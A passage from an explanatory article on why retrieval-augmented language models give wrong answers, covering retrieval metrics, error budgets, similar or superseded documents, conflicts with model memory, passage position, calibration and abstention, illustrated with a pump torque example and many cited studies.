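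They also tested what a perfect search could achieve. They selected the best five of 25 passages for each question, using relevance labels made with knowledge of the answer. The models still answered 9 to 18 percent of questions wrongly. For 13 percent of the questions, none of the 25 passages was relevant, so the right response was to abstain. Selecting passages by utility instead of relevance reduced wrong answers to 3 to 11 percent, but raised correct answers by less than two points. Removing strong distractors mainly turned wrong answers into abstentions. That would be valuable for questions about torque values, but a live system doesn't have the labels needed to select passages this way.

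UDCG still depends on how relevance is defined. If any casing-bolt torque counts as relevant, the 2019 table adds to the score instead of reducing it. The calculation also requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Because the score treats each passage separately, repeated passages raise it. Five copies of the 2024 torque table, each with a utility of 0.9, would score 0.71, close to the maximum, even if the technician also needed the rule on oiled threads.

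### Counting distinct facts

Coverage-based scores deal with repetition by counting facts instead of passages. Someone first lists the set $F$ of facts that a full answer needs. If $F_i$ is the set of those facts found in chunk $i$, then

$$\mathrm{coverage}@k=\frac{|F_1\cup F_2\cup\dots\cup F_k|}{|F|}$$

The oiled-thread question needs two facts, the torque and the reduction. Coverage is 1 when the search finds both, 0.5 when it finds only the torque table and its copy, and 0 when it finds only the chunks on inspection and tightening order. Coverage is still 1 when the search returns the 2019 table along with the right chunks, because distractors do not lower the score.

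A related score, α-nDCG, also accounts for rank and gives less credit each time a fact is repeated. In a common setting, a fact counts half as much the second time it appears and a quarter as much the third time.

Samuel and colleagues tested whether retrieval scores predict how complete the answers are. They built 15 retrieval set-ups from five search methods, each used alone or with one of two rerankers, and connected them to systems that write cited answers. They used 19 detailed report requests about foreign news and 55 shorter questions from the 2024 TREC task. A language model then measured what share of the needed facts each answer included with a suitable citation.

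Across individual requests, α-nDCG correlated with answer completeness at 0.26 to 0.56, depending on the system and the question set. Ordinary nDCG, calculated from relevance labels, barely correlated with completeness for the report requests, at −0.02 to 0.14. It did better on the shorter questions, at 0.29 to 0.35, probably because one good document can often answer them. Regulatory questions that require several provisions seem closer to the report requests, so counting facts is probably worth the extra work for them.

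When scores were averaged over all the report requests, the link was stronger for simple systems. For a system that searched once, the correlation between a set-up's average α-nDCG and the average completeness of its reports was 0.81. It was 0.49 for the same system with three queries, and 0.29 for an iterative system that kept searching for missing information. With only 15 set-ups, a correlation of 0.29 could easily be due to chance.

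An iterative system can partly make up for a weak search by changing its queries, but the iterative system's reports were no better overall. On average, they contained 54 percent of the needed facts, compared with 56 percent for the system that searched once.

These results support using retrieval scores to choose between searches for a simple system. They are weaker evidence that counting facts is always better than ordinary nDCG, which predicted the averages of the single-search system about as well (0.85). The evidence comes from news and web pages, and language models did much of the grading. In a separate test with videos, better retrieval went with more accurate articles but not more complete ones.

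### Whether to favour precision or coverage

Sending more chunks to the model makes it more likely that every needed fact is included, but adds noise. Stricter filtering removes noise but may remove something essential. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) describes this trade-off as a basic problem in search design, and developers disagree about which risk to accept.

Singh (2026), in *TechRAG*, deliberately favours precision in a system for searching several thousand papers on tyres and vehicle dynamics. Singh argues that weak, repeated or contradictory passages can damage the answer because a language model does not skip poor search results as a person can. The finished search reached a precision at 5 of 0.78 and a recall of 0.60 on ten questions. Singh did not test whether the higher precision improved the answers. In the Wyoming study, restricting the search raised precision without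 significantly changing the share of correct answers.

*Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), which adjusts the number of retrieved chunks for each question, takes the opposite position. It accepts lower precision because missing critical evidence often does more harm than including mildly noisy text.

*ANN Search* (2026) found that reducing recall from 1.0 to 0.4 changed a measure of answer quality by at most 1.2 percent, including on biomedical questions. This does not show that recall of useful chunks hardly matters. Recall there means the share of the exact nearest neighbours that an approximate search also returns, and the chunks that replace the missing ones can be almost as close to the question and just as useful. The quality measure also compares the general similarity of two texts, so it would probably score an answer of 45 N·m nearly the same as one of 60 N·m.

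For a technical collection, the evidence on distractors suggests first making sure that all the needed facts reach the model, then removing chunks that contradict them, such as superseded editions. Parts lists and other weak distractors are less urgent. In Wang and colleagues' test, adding the right passage cut the share of misled answers by 28 points when the misleading passage was true and by 54 points when it was false. In the other experiments, where the right passage was already present, strong distractors lowered scores by 5 to 11 points. This comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and measures.

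### An error budget

Even a complete and clean context doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Beyond Alternative Text*, tested four very small models on two scientific papers and found errors even when the search had retrieved the right evidence. One model gave only two of three requested scores. Another swapped the left and right axes of a graph, although the retrieved text stated which was which. Retrieval scores don't measure these mistakes, whatever the model's size, though larger models should make fewer of them.

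An error budget shows how much each part of a system contributes. Let $s$ be the share of questions for which the context is sufficient for the correct answer. Let $e_1$ be the share of those that the system answers wrongly, and $e_0$ the share it answers wrongly when the context is insufficient. For $N$ questions, the expected number of wrong answers is

$$E=N\,\big[s\,e_1+(1-s)\,e_0\big]$$

In this invented example, the pump maker tests 1,000 questions. The context is sufficient for 90 percent of them, or 900, and the system answers 7 percent of those wrongly, which makes 63 errors. It answers half of the other 100 wrongly, which adds 50. The next table shows how different improvements would reduce the total of 113 wrong answers.

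| Change | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 113 |
| Sufficient context for 95% of questions | about 92 |
| Sufficient context for every question | 70 |
| Half as many errors when context is sufficient | about 82 |
| Half as many wrong answers when context is insufficient | 88 |

Raising the share of questions with sufficient context from 90 to 95 percent halves retrieval failures but removes only about a fifth of the wrong answers. Even perfect retrieval would leave 70 wrong answers, because the model still makes mistakes with good evidence. With these figures, halving the model's error rate on good evidence would help more than halving retrieval failures.

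The calculation also shows when a larger k stops being worthwhile. Suppose the pump maker reaches 95 percent by sending more chunks, and the added distractors raise the error rate with sufficient context from 7 to 10 percent. The system then gives 95 + 25 = 120 wrong answers, more than before. Sending more chunks reduces errors only if the error rate with sufficient context stays below about 9.3 percent.

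A developer can estimate these rates by asking specialists to check a random sample of questions. The specialists record whether the context for each question supported the correct answer and whether the system answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained.

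## How retrieved passages lead a model to a wrong answer

More than half of the wrong answers in the pump maker's error budget came from questions for which the model had sufficient context. Retrieved text can cause such errors when it describes a similar record, fits a different reading of the question, contains a mistake, or contradicts something the model already had right.

### A similar record beside the right one

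A model that receives both torque tables, each with its date, can still copy the wrong figure. It writes by estimating which words are likely to come next, given everything in the prompt. Both tables make a torque in N·m likely after "casing bolts". Only the year makes the correct figure, 60, more likely than 45, and the year may be in a heading hundreds of words from the figure.

*Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company Seekr measured this kind of confusion by asking two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements under three conditions.

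| Context | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

With the similar statements added, Llama's wrong answers rose from 4 to 12 and Qwen's from 6 to 10. Qwen's increase is small enough to be chance. Seekr also traced which source influenced each answer and found that the models sometimes relied on the wrong year's statement even though they had the right one.

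The last row counts only the questions the models answered. Seekr attributes most of that row's much larger drop to the search, which often picked the wrong record. When documents are nearly identical, search errors therefore seem to be the bigger problem, but fixing them would still leave the 5 to 10 points the models lost while reading.

The similar record can also be another row of the same table. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that work with scanned financial records, asks for the combined balance of the states' and territories' unemployment accounts on June 30, 1945, without the railroad account. The correct figure, $6,679,298,407.45, is in the "Subtotal" row. The "Total" row includes the railroad account and gives $7,315,691,196.62, almost 10 percent more. The question doesn't name the row, so the model has to work out what each one includes. *TreasuryQA Bench* lists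 the total among the known wrong answers.

The same error can occur in medicine. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about the drug in the question. Every claim in such an answer comes from a real document.

Newer models still have trouble with similar records, though the evidence is less direct. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), GPT-5 received the top five chunks from a search of US company filings. With the search method that worked best for single-document questions, it answered 26.2 percent of those questions fully correctly, compared with 10.8 percent of questions spanning several companies and 14.0 percent of questions spanning several years. Some of the wrong answers came from failed searches or reasoning errors rather than confusion between records.

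*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test of models that search the web, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The most common cause of error was failed retrieval, at 38.8 percent, followed by sources on the right topic whose details didn't answer the question. Neither test shows how often a current model picks the wrong record when the right one is also in the context, so it is unclear how much newer models have improved on Seekr's figures.

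### A question that fits several records

Sometimes the model can't pick the right record because the question doesn't identify it, as when a technician asks for "the casing-bolt torque" without naming the pump. A careful system would ask which pump the technician means or list the torque for each pump. Many models instead choose one interpretation and don't mention the others.

Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, studied this failure with questions about Indian mutual funds. One question, "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?", has two correct answers because the fund is sold in two versions with different fees. Over the same three years, one version returned 14.72 percent a year and the other 13.97 percent, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million rupees.

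In the first experiment, a lookup tool returned either several clearly labelled figures or a single figure with an ambiguous label, which was not the one needed to answer the question. Three models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126 with the labelled figures and 96 out of 126 with the ambiguous one.

For example, GPT-4.1 received a question about the net inflow of money into equity funds and a record with the field "growth: 84955". That number was the change in the funds' total assets, which also depends on market prices. GPT-4.1 took the label from the question and reported the number as the net inflow. The actual net inflow was about a third as large. The prompt also told the models to use any data provided, which probably made this error more likely.

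Yadav and colleagues then tested whether clearer labels alone would help by giving three small models the same single records with the fields renamed to describe what each figure measured. Where the record concerned a different company, fund or calculation method, wrongly labelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. Where it held a quantity closely related to the one requested, they fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72. A clear label might therefore stop a model from using another pump's torque, but not from giving the torque for loosening a bolt when the technician asked about tightening it.

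A question can also leave out a fact about the user. In another experiment, an AI agent had to calculate the tax on a sale of fund units. The investor had already used part of a tax exemption that year, but the question didn't mention it. The correct tax was 26,145 rupees. An agent that didn't check the investor's records would arrive at 18,345 rupees, and one that used the tax rule from before July 2024 would arrive at 23,516. Weaker agents assumed a typical investor or applied an outdated rule.

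The best recent models handle underspecified questions much better. When the records showed both versions of a fund, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stated which version or type of investment each figure referred to in every answer that counted. Across all eleven models in that experiment, 149 of 713 answers were based on one reading without saying so, and five models produced 140 of those.

With the single ambiguous figure, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38 wrong answers out of 126, and in most other cases it pointed out the mismatch or asked the user. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a current model, gave at least 99 wrong answers, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid this error.

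These figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Yadav and colleagues wrote the questions to be ambiguous, and for the tax experiment they chose models that had failed in earlier trials. AI models did most of the scoring, although a person who rescored 50 answers from the first experiment largely agreed with their scores.

### Documents that are wrong, superseded or retracted

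An answer that is faithful to a wrong document is also wrong, and the document often contains no sign of the problem. A 2019 manual contains no notice that a 2024 edition will replace it, and a paper's text stays the same after a journal retracts it.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examines corrections to European Union laws, which the EU publishes as separate documents, leaving the original publication unchanged. The French text of one directive originally required at least one year of record-keeping, and the correction changed this to two. A system that indexes only the original can give the wrong period and cite an official page for it.

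Gracia searched a public dataset of EU law that developers use to train language models. Of the 2,082 corrections that the search could check, 1,989 (95.5 percent) were missing, so the dataset still contained the original errors. In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the rule. Excluding changes of scope, the most debatable category, the number was 20. A search collection built from the acts as first published would contain the same errors.

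A model's own knowledge is not a reliable check on errors in retrieved passages. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections without giving them any documents. Most answers matched neither the erroneous version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45 percent) matched the erroneous version.

Gracia then showed the models the original and corrected passages together and asked which one applied.

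| Information with the two passages | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Name of the law and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| The same, with each passage's date and a label marking the correction | 92.9% |

Without dates and labels, the models, even the larger ones, did hardly better than chance at choosing the corrected version. When these were included, the four larger models chose it 99 to 100 percent of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, 65 percent. The five models had between 7 and 235 billion parameters and didn't include the leading commercial ones.

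The label made the task easy because it identified one passage as a correction. In a technical collection, dates alone may not show which passage applies. A 2024 service bulletin might cover only pumps above a certain serial number, so the older torque value would still be right for the rest. The label should therefore state when a document appeared, what it replaces and which products it covers.

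Gracia's classification of the errors is also limited, because an AI model did nearly all the readings and a law student reviewed only the examples. The side-by-side result depends less on those judgments, since the models only had to answer A or B.

Retracted research presents the same difficulty. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a large training collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those searched for. For 79 percent of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Earlier studies that Gracia cites found that chat models do not flag retractions. Later papers can also repeat the retracted findings. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, 53 percent had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction.

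A collection's owner could have the indexing program check each paper against a public database of research papers and remove or label the retracted ones. One such database, OpenAlex, marked 392 of those 397 papers as retracted. The program would need to repeat the check regularly, because journals can retract a paper years after it enters the collection.

An authoritative source can also contain an uncorrected error. In January 2026 the US National Archives issued a press release with an error about an engraved copy of the Declaration of Independence. According to the GDELT Project's *The Declaration Of Independence, NARA & The Limits Of "Authoritative" AI Search*, AI models that searched the web repeated the error because they treated the Archives as a trusted source. False text that someone plants in an open collection can have the same effect.

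Checking several documents helps only if they are independent. If four manuals copied their torque value from the 2019 edition, the model may receive four passages that give 45 N·m and one that gives 60 N·m. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, notes that it is still unclear how models combine groups of conflicting passages, so a developer shouldn't assume that the model will prefer the newest value to the most frequent one.

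### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A model that answers a question correctly from its training can answer it wrongly when given a document containing an error. Wu, Wu and Zou tested this in *ClashEval* (2024) by changing the answers in documents about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. The models tested, including GPT-4o, replaced a correct answer with the document's false one more than 60 percent of the time. They did so less often when the false value was implausible, and more often when their confidence in the original answer was low.

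Both patterns raise the risk of wrong answers about torque values. A change from 60 to 45 N·m is plausible, and few models would have reliably learned the right figure for one particular pump.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, ran a similar test on 15 newer systems. They first asked each model a set of questions without documents and kept those it answered correctly. They then gave it a passage in which they had edited one statement to support a particular wrong answer. If $K$ is the set of questions the model first answered correctly, the misleading rate is

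$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac{\text{questions in }K\text{ on which the model now gives the false answer}}{\text{questions in }K}$$

They used two instructions. A strict one told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. A soft one let the model use its own knowledge when the documents contradicted it. The next table shows average misleading rates for trivia questions and English-language medical exam questions.

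| Model or group | Trivia, strict | Trivia, soft | Medical, strict | Medical, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Seven commercial-service models, average | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Four small open models, average | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four models trained to search, average | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

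The large commercial models gave the false answer much less often than the small ones, but GPT-5.6 still gave it for about one question in five under the strict instruction. The soft instruction reduced the rate for every system. The models trained to search may have high rates because their training rewards using search results, but they also differ from the other models in size and design.

The rates probably understate the risk for specialist documents. Zhou and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer from memory, so it always had a correct answer to compare with the false one. If the pump's torque was not in a model's training data, the model has no remembered figure to compare with the one in the manual.

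A low misleading rate isn't always a good sign, though, because a model that ignored every document would score zero. Suppose a document and the model's memory disagree on 100 questions, and the document is right on 90 of them and memory on the other ten. A model that always follows the document gets ten wrong. One that follows its memory a fifth of the time, whichever source is right, gets 26 wrong.

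The soft instruction would therefore help most if models could identify when their own knowledge is more reliable. For general-knowledge questions, it seems to have little downside. In the trivia test, average accuracy with unedited passages was almost the same under both instructions. In a separate check on 500 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, the strict instruction raised the misleading rate by 14.0 and 9.7 points, but the models did not clearly correct more of the answers they had first got wrong.

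These results don't transfer easily to the pump manual example, where the documents are usually the only good source. If the collection contains only current editions, a strict instruction still seems reasonable. If it may contain old ones, the developer could ask the model to report any conflict between the manual and what the model learned in training, so the technician can check.

Instruction tuning, a later training stage that teaches a model to carry out requests, is partly responsible for the tendency to follow documents. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared Gemma3-27B, a Google model, before and after this stage. They gave both versions a distractor along with trivia questions that the models could answer without documents. The earlier version still answered 79.5 percent correctly and 15.8 percent wrongly. The instruction-tuned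 version answered 8.5 percent correctly and 29.7 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. After instruction tuning, the model answered from memory less often and gave more wrong answers.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by not making good use of a helpful document. Yeh and Li gave the instruction-tuned version a relevant passage for each question. It got 6.5 percent of the questions it could already answer without the passage wrong, compared with 27.8 percent of those it couldn't, which is the group where retrieval matters most.

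To look for a cause, Yeh and Li compared the model's internal state with and without the passage, just before it began to answer. A relevant passage changed this state surprisingly little, even for questions that the model couldn't answer without one. They suggest that weak memory and retrieved evidence may compete without either clearly dominating. A simpler explanation for at least some of the errors is that the context may have been insufficient, since Yeh and Li counted a passage as relevant even if it supported only part of the answer.

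### Position and length

The order of the text can affect the answer even when the content stays the same. To write each word, a language model gives different weights to different parts of the prompt, depending partly on their position. In a longer prompt, the same total weight is spread over more text.

*Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023), made the effect of passage position well known. They gave models 20 passages, one of which contained the answer, and changed its position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76 percent of questions correctly when that passage came first, 54 percent when it was in the middle and 63 percent when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56 percent correctly, slightly more than when the answer was in the middle.

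Newer models show a weaker and less regular pattern. Zhou and colleagues placed the false statement near the beginning, middle or end of its passage. The next table shows the misleading rate for trivia questions under the strict instruction.

| Model or group | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4% | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 19.1% |
| All 15 systems, average | 31.4% | 30.3% | 37.0% |

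On average, false statements misled models most when they came at the end of the passage, though position made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 and a few points' difference for Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller test that compared the same questions in each position confirmed that the end was the most misleading, but found no clear difference between the beginning and the middle. Zhou and colleagues varied the position within one passage, so their results don't show the effect of reordering whole chunks.

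Position can still have a large effect when the passages give the model no other basis for choosing. When Gracia tested passages without dates or labels, the four larger models chose whichever passage came second 82 to 95 percent of the time. They picked the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs, compared with 235 of 236 when the passages had dates and labels.

The mutual-fund experiment found a preference for the first position instead. When a table showed both versions of a fund, 130 of the 145 answers that gave both returns began with the one in the first column. Reversing the columns changed the order of the returns in 61 of 84 cases. This effect is milder because both figures appeared with their labels, but a hurried reader might take the first one.

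A developer who places the best chunk first or last is relying on a positional bias that varies between models and tasks. Labelling the chunks clearly is safer. The developer can also rerun the same questions with the chunks in a different order. If an answer changes, it probably depended on the chunks' position.

The effects of length and distractors are hard to separate, because a longer context usually contains more distractors. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) kept the number and length of the passages the same and replaced the strong distractors with weaker ones. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 4 to 6 points, so length can't explain that part of the loss in accuracy. The models were very small, with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and a large model would probably gain less.

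Commercial systems now accept whole files, but their accuracy varies by system and type of question. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. On questions about specific contents of Word files, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.5 percent, GPT-5.5 Thinking 68.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.3 percent, while people who worked through the files a single time scored 78.6 percent. On expert questions requiring several steps of reasoning, the best system scored 59.3 percent. These scores also depend on how well each system parsed the files, so they can't show how much of the error came from file length.

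## Why the wrong answer looks certain, and when systems decline to answer

The finished answer shows none of these causes. People often call such an answer confident, but the word covers three different things.

A language model can write a guess in the same style as a fact, so how sure an answer sounds is poor evidence of whether it is correct. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how much protection copper horse armour gives in the video game Minecraft. Llama 3.3 70B, which came out before the item existed, answered without hedging that it gives 8 points, but the correct figure is 4.

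A stated probability is a number the model generates when prompted for the chance that its answer is right. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of the answer, so it may not match how often the model's answers are right.

Agreement is how often repeated answers match. The developer sends the same question several times, with a setting that lets the model vary its wording, and counts how many answers give the same figure.

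### Calibration and coverage

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match the share of correct answers, so that 80 percent of the answers marked "80 percent" are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by stated probability and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

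Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average stated probability. In this invented example, the pump maker's system answers 100 questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11. The system is overconfident in every group, but the developer can still use its probabilities by making it abstain when they fall below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that it still answers.

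| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Wrong answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 31 | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 81% | 13 | 12 |
| 95% | 40% | 90% | 4 | 33 |

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong torque value does three times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 75 percent. The system would therefore answer the questions it marks "80 percent". But only 21 of those 30 answers (70 percent) are right, and the 9 wrong ones count triple, so the answers do more harm than good overall.

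Calibration alone isn't enough either. A model that assigned 69 percent confidence to every answer in this example would be perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions with retrieved passages. The models' stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. A right answer also received a higher stated probability than a wrong one only 55 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

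Larger models are also overconfident. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages so that many no longer allowed a reliable answer. When asked for their confidence levels, models gave the maximum for more than 73 percent of their responses, although only 40 to 69 percent were correct. A confidence threshold cannot separate correct from incorrect responses that have the same score.

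Retrieved text can add to the overconfidence. Liu and colleagues gave two models the right passage alone, then added two others to it. When the added passages were irrelevant, the models' average stated probability rose. When they supported a wrong answer, and so contradicted the right passage, the average stayed about the same, while ECE rose by roughly a third.

### The sufficient-context study

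Joren and colleagues examined how models behave when the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. They first needed a way to label thousands of contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Their definition of sufficiency doesn't depend on whether the supported answer is true, so a rater needs only the question and the context to apply it.

The test of possible raters used 115 examples with human labels. Many were deliberately difficult, with contexts that mentioned the right names but didn't answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human label 93 percent of the time when given instructions and one worked example, and 87 percent without the worked example. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text gave 81 percent. With so few examples, the best rater's true accuracy could be anywhere from 87 to 96 percent.

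Supplying documents made the models abstain less.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this fall is desirable, because the documents often supplied the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Insufficient context was common, accounting for 55.4 percent of the contexts in one set of questions that require combining several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of retrieved text alone may make a model more confident, which fits the later finding about irrelevant passages.

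Refusing every question with insufficient context would discard many right answers, because the models answered 35 to 62 percent of those questions correctly. In many cases they had probably learned the answer in training. In others they guessed right on a yes-or-no question, or supplied one missing fact from memory and took the rest from the context. Some contexts were in fact sufficient, but the rater had mislabelled them.

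That drawback is probably smaller for a service manual, since models rarely learn a particular pump's torque in training, and a technician can't check a figure the model recalls from training against any page.

### What newer models do

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some of them from 2026, on questions about Minecraft. The searchable collection was the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. The wiki contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 were about features that players documented only later, so their answers were not in the collection or, as far as the researchers could establish, in the models' training data. They ran 13 of the models both with and without a written reasoning step, which made 40 configurations.

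| Average over 40 configurations | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing, on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Thakur and colleagues found that documents made models more willing to abstain. This seems to contradict the earlier study by Joren and colleagues because the two studies counted different questions. Joren and colleagues measured abstention across all questions, including those that the documents answered, while Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that nobody could have answered from the available sources. A wiki page that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but no copper, probably helps a model notice that copper is missing.

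More searching partly undid this benefit while adding almost nothing to accuracy. After one search, the model GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it answered from a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube. Other changes meant to improve retrieval had a similar effect. Sending ten chunks instead of five lowered the rate of correct abstention from 56.8 to 51.7 percent in 11 models, and adding both reworded queries and a reranker lowered it in all 12 models tested. Each change probably brings in more text that resembles an answer.

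After one search, models also denied that the item or feature existed in 13.8 percent of responses to the unanswerable questions, a failure that a simple count of refusals would miss. For example, Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and so gives 0 points. A technician who asks about a seal kit released after the last index update could get the same kind of reply, and might believe that the pump has no such kit when the kit is only missing from the collection.

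Neither size nor release date predicted which models would abstain correctly, although larger models gave more accurate answers. With one search, correct abstention rates ranged from 13.0 percent for Qwen3-Next to 87.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning turned off. In that setting, Gemini attempted only 78.7 percent of the answerable questions. The test covers a single game and leaves out the largest commercial models, so it doesn't show how well the best current systems abstain.

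Search helps less when no document could settle the question. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about future events, questions with false premises, and ambiguous questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" With search, the average abstention rate on these questions fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. One model with 3 billion parameters accounts for more than half of that fall, and the others changed by less than six points. Models with search did worst on questions that left out necessary information, abstaining only 22 percent of the time.

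A model may detect that information is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of under-specified questions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, raised the rates of both detection and abstention, but the abstention rate remained lower.

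Deciding whether to answer is harder with several documents than with one. In Muhamed and colleagues' test, the best model refused correctly 73.0 percent of the time with one document and 47.4 percent with several. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, such as a contradiction or a missing fact, so these figures understate how often models recognised that something was wrong.

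### Why asking again does not reveal the error

When stated probabilities are unreliable, comparing repeated answers can help reveal a guess, but not if every attempt starts from the same bad retrieval. A model that is guessing a torque may give 40, 55 and 70 N·m on three attempts, and the spread is a useful warning. With the same bad retrieval behind all three, the attempts can agree on one wrong value and give no such warning.

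Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, gives the example of a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search settled on Ramesses II, who is associated with a neighbouring temple, and the model named Ramesses II in all five attempts.

The probability of an answer $r$ to a question $q$ depends on which context $c$ the search returns:

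$$p(r\mid q)=\sum_{c}p(r\mid q,c)\;p(c\mid q)$$

Asking the model again varies the answer within a given context, which is the first factor. It doesn't vary the context unless the search itself changes. With an unchanged index and the same query, a search normally returns the same chunks, so one context $c^{*}$ has nearly all the probability and the sum reduces to

$$p(r\mid q)\approx p(r\mid q,c^{*})$$

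Suppose the search always returns the 2019 torque table, and 98 percent of the time the model copies its figure, 45 N·m. The chance that five answers all give 45 N·m is $0.98^5$, or about 90 percent. If the search always returned the 2024 table instead, five answers of 60 N·m would be just as likely, so agreement alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Asking a hundred times would only give a better estimate of how often the model copies the table, not of how likely the table is to be right.

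Julka measured how common such stable errors are by asking GPT-4o-mini each question five times, using six sets of medical and general-knowledge questions. The five answers showed no disagreement for 59 percent of the 280 errors under dense retrieval and 42 percent of the 339 errors under graph retrieval, which follows links between people, places and things named in the documents. Asking more times helped only a little. On one question set, the share of dense-retrieval errors with no disagreement fell from 79 percent after five answers to 68 percent after 20.

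These percentages are an upper limit on the errors caused by a fixed bad retrieval, because a model can also repeat a mistake from its training despite having the right passage, and some questions were ambiguous. Agreement still helps with the remaining errors, where the answers vary.

To catch more of the stable errors, Julka accepted an answer from the graph system only if it passed three checks. The repeated answers had to vary little, the retrieved passages could not on balance contradict the answer, and the graph had to contain a path from the things named in the question to the thing named in the answer. Of the answers that passed, 91.9 percent were correct, compared with 69.7 percent of all answers. But only 86 of 1,117 answers passed, a coverage of 7.7 percent, and the checks rejected about nine in ten of the correct answers.

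More than half of the accepted answers came from one clinical question set, where the system was already 94.6 percent accurate and Julka had tuned the graph check. On the other five sets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers were correct (81.6 percent), compared with about 63 percent of all answers. The improvement is therefore real but smaller than it appears from the headline figure. Across all six sets, agreement alone reached 81.4 percent at the same coverage, so the additional checks did contribute.

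The rule would be little use for torque values. Its graph check needs a named thing in the answer, so it can't accept a number alone. The other two checks wouldn't reject the 2019 table's 45 N·m, because the model repeats that value consistently and the passage supports it.

A more promising test is to change what the system retrieves. Julka suggests removing the dominant piece of evidence and asking again, but has not tested this as a working method. If the developer removed the 2019 chunk and the answer changed from 45 to 60 N·m, this would expose a conflict that repeating the question could not. If the answer stayed the same, it might still be wrong, since several old documents can contain the same figure.

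### Instructions to abstain

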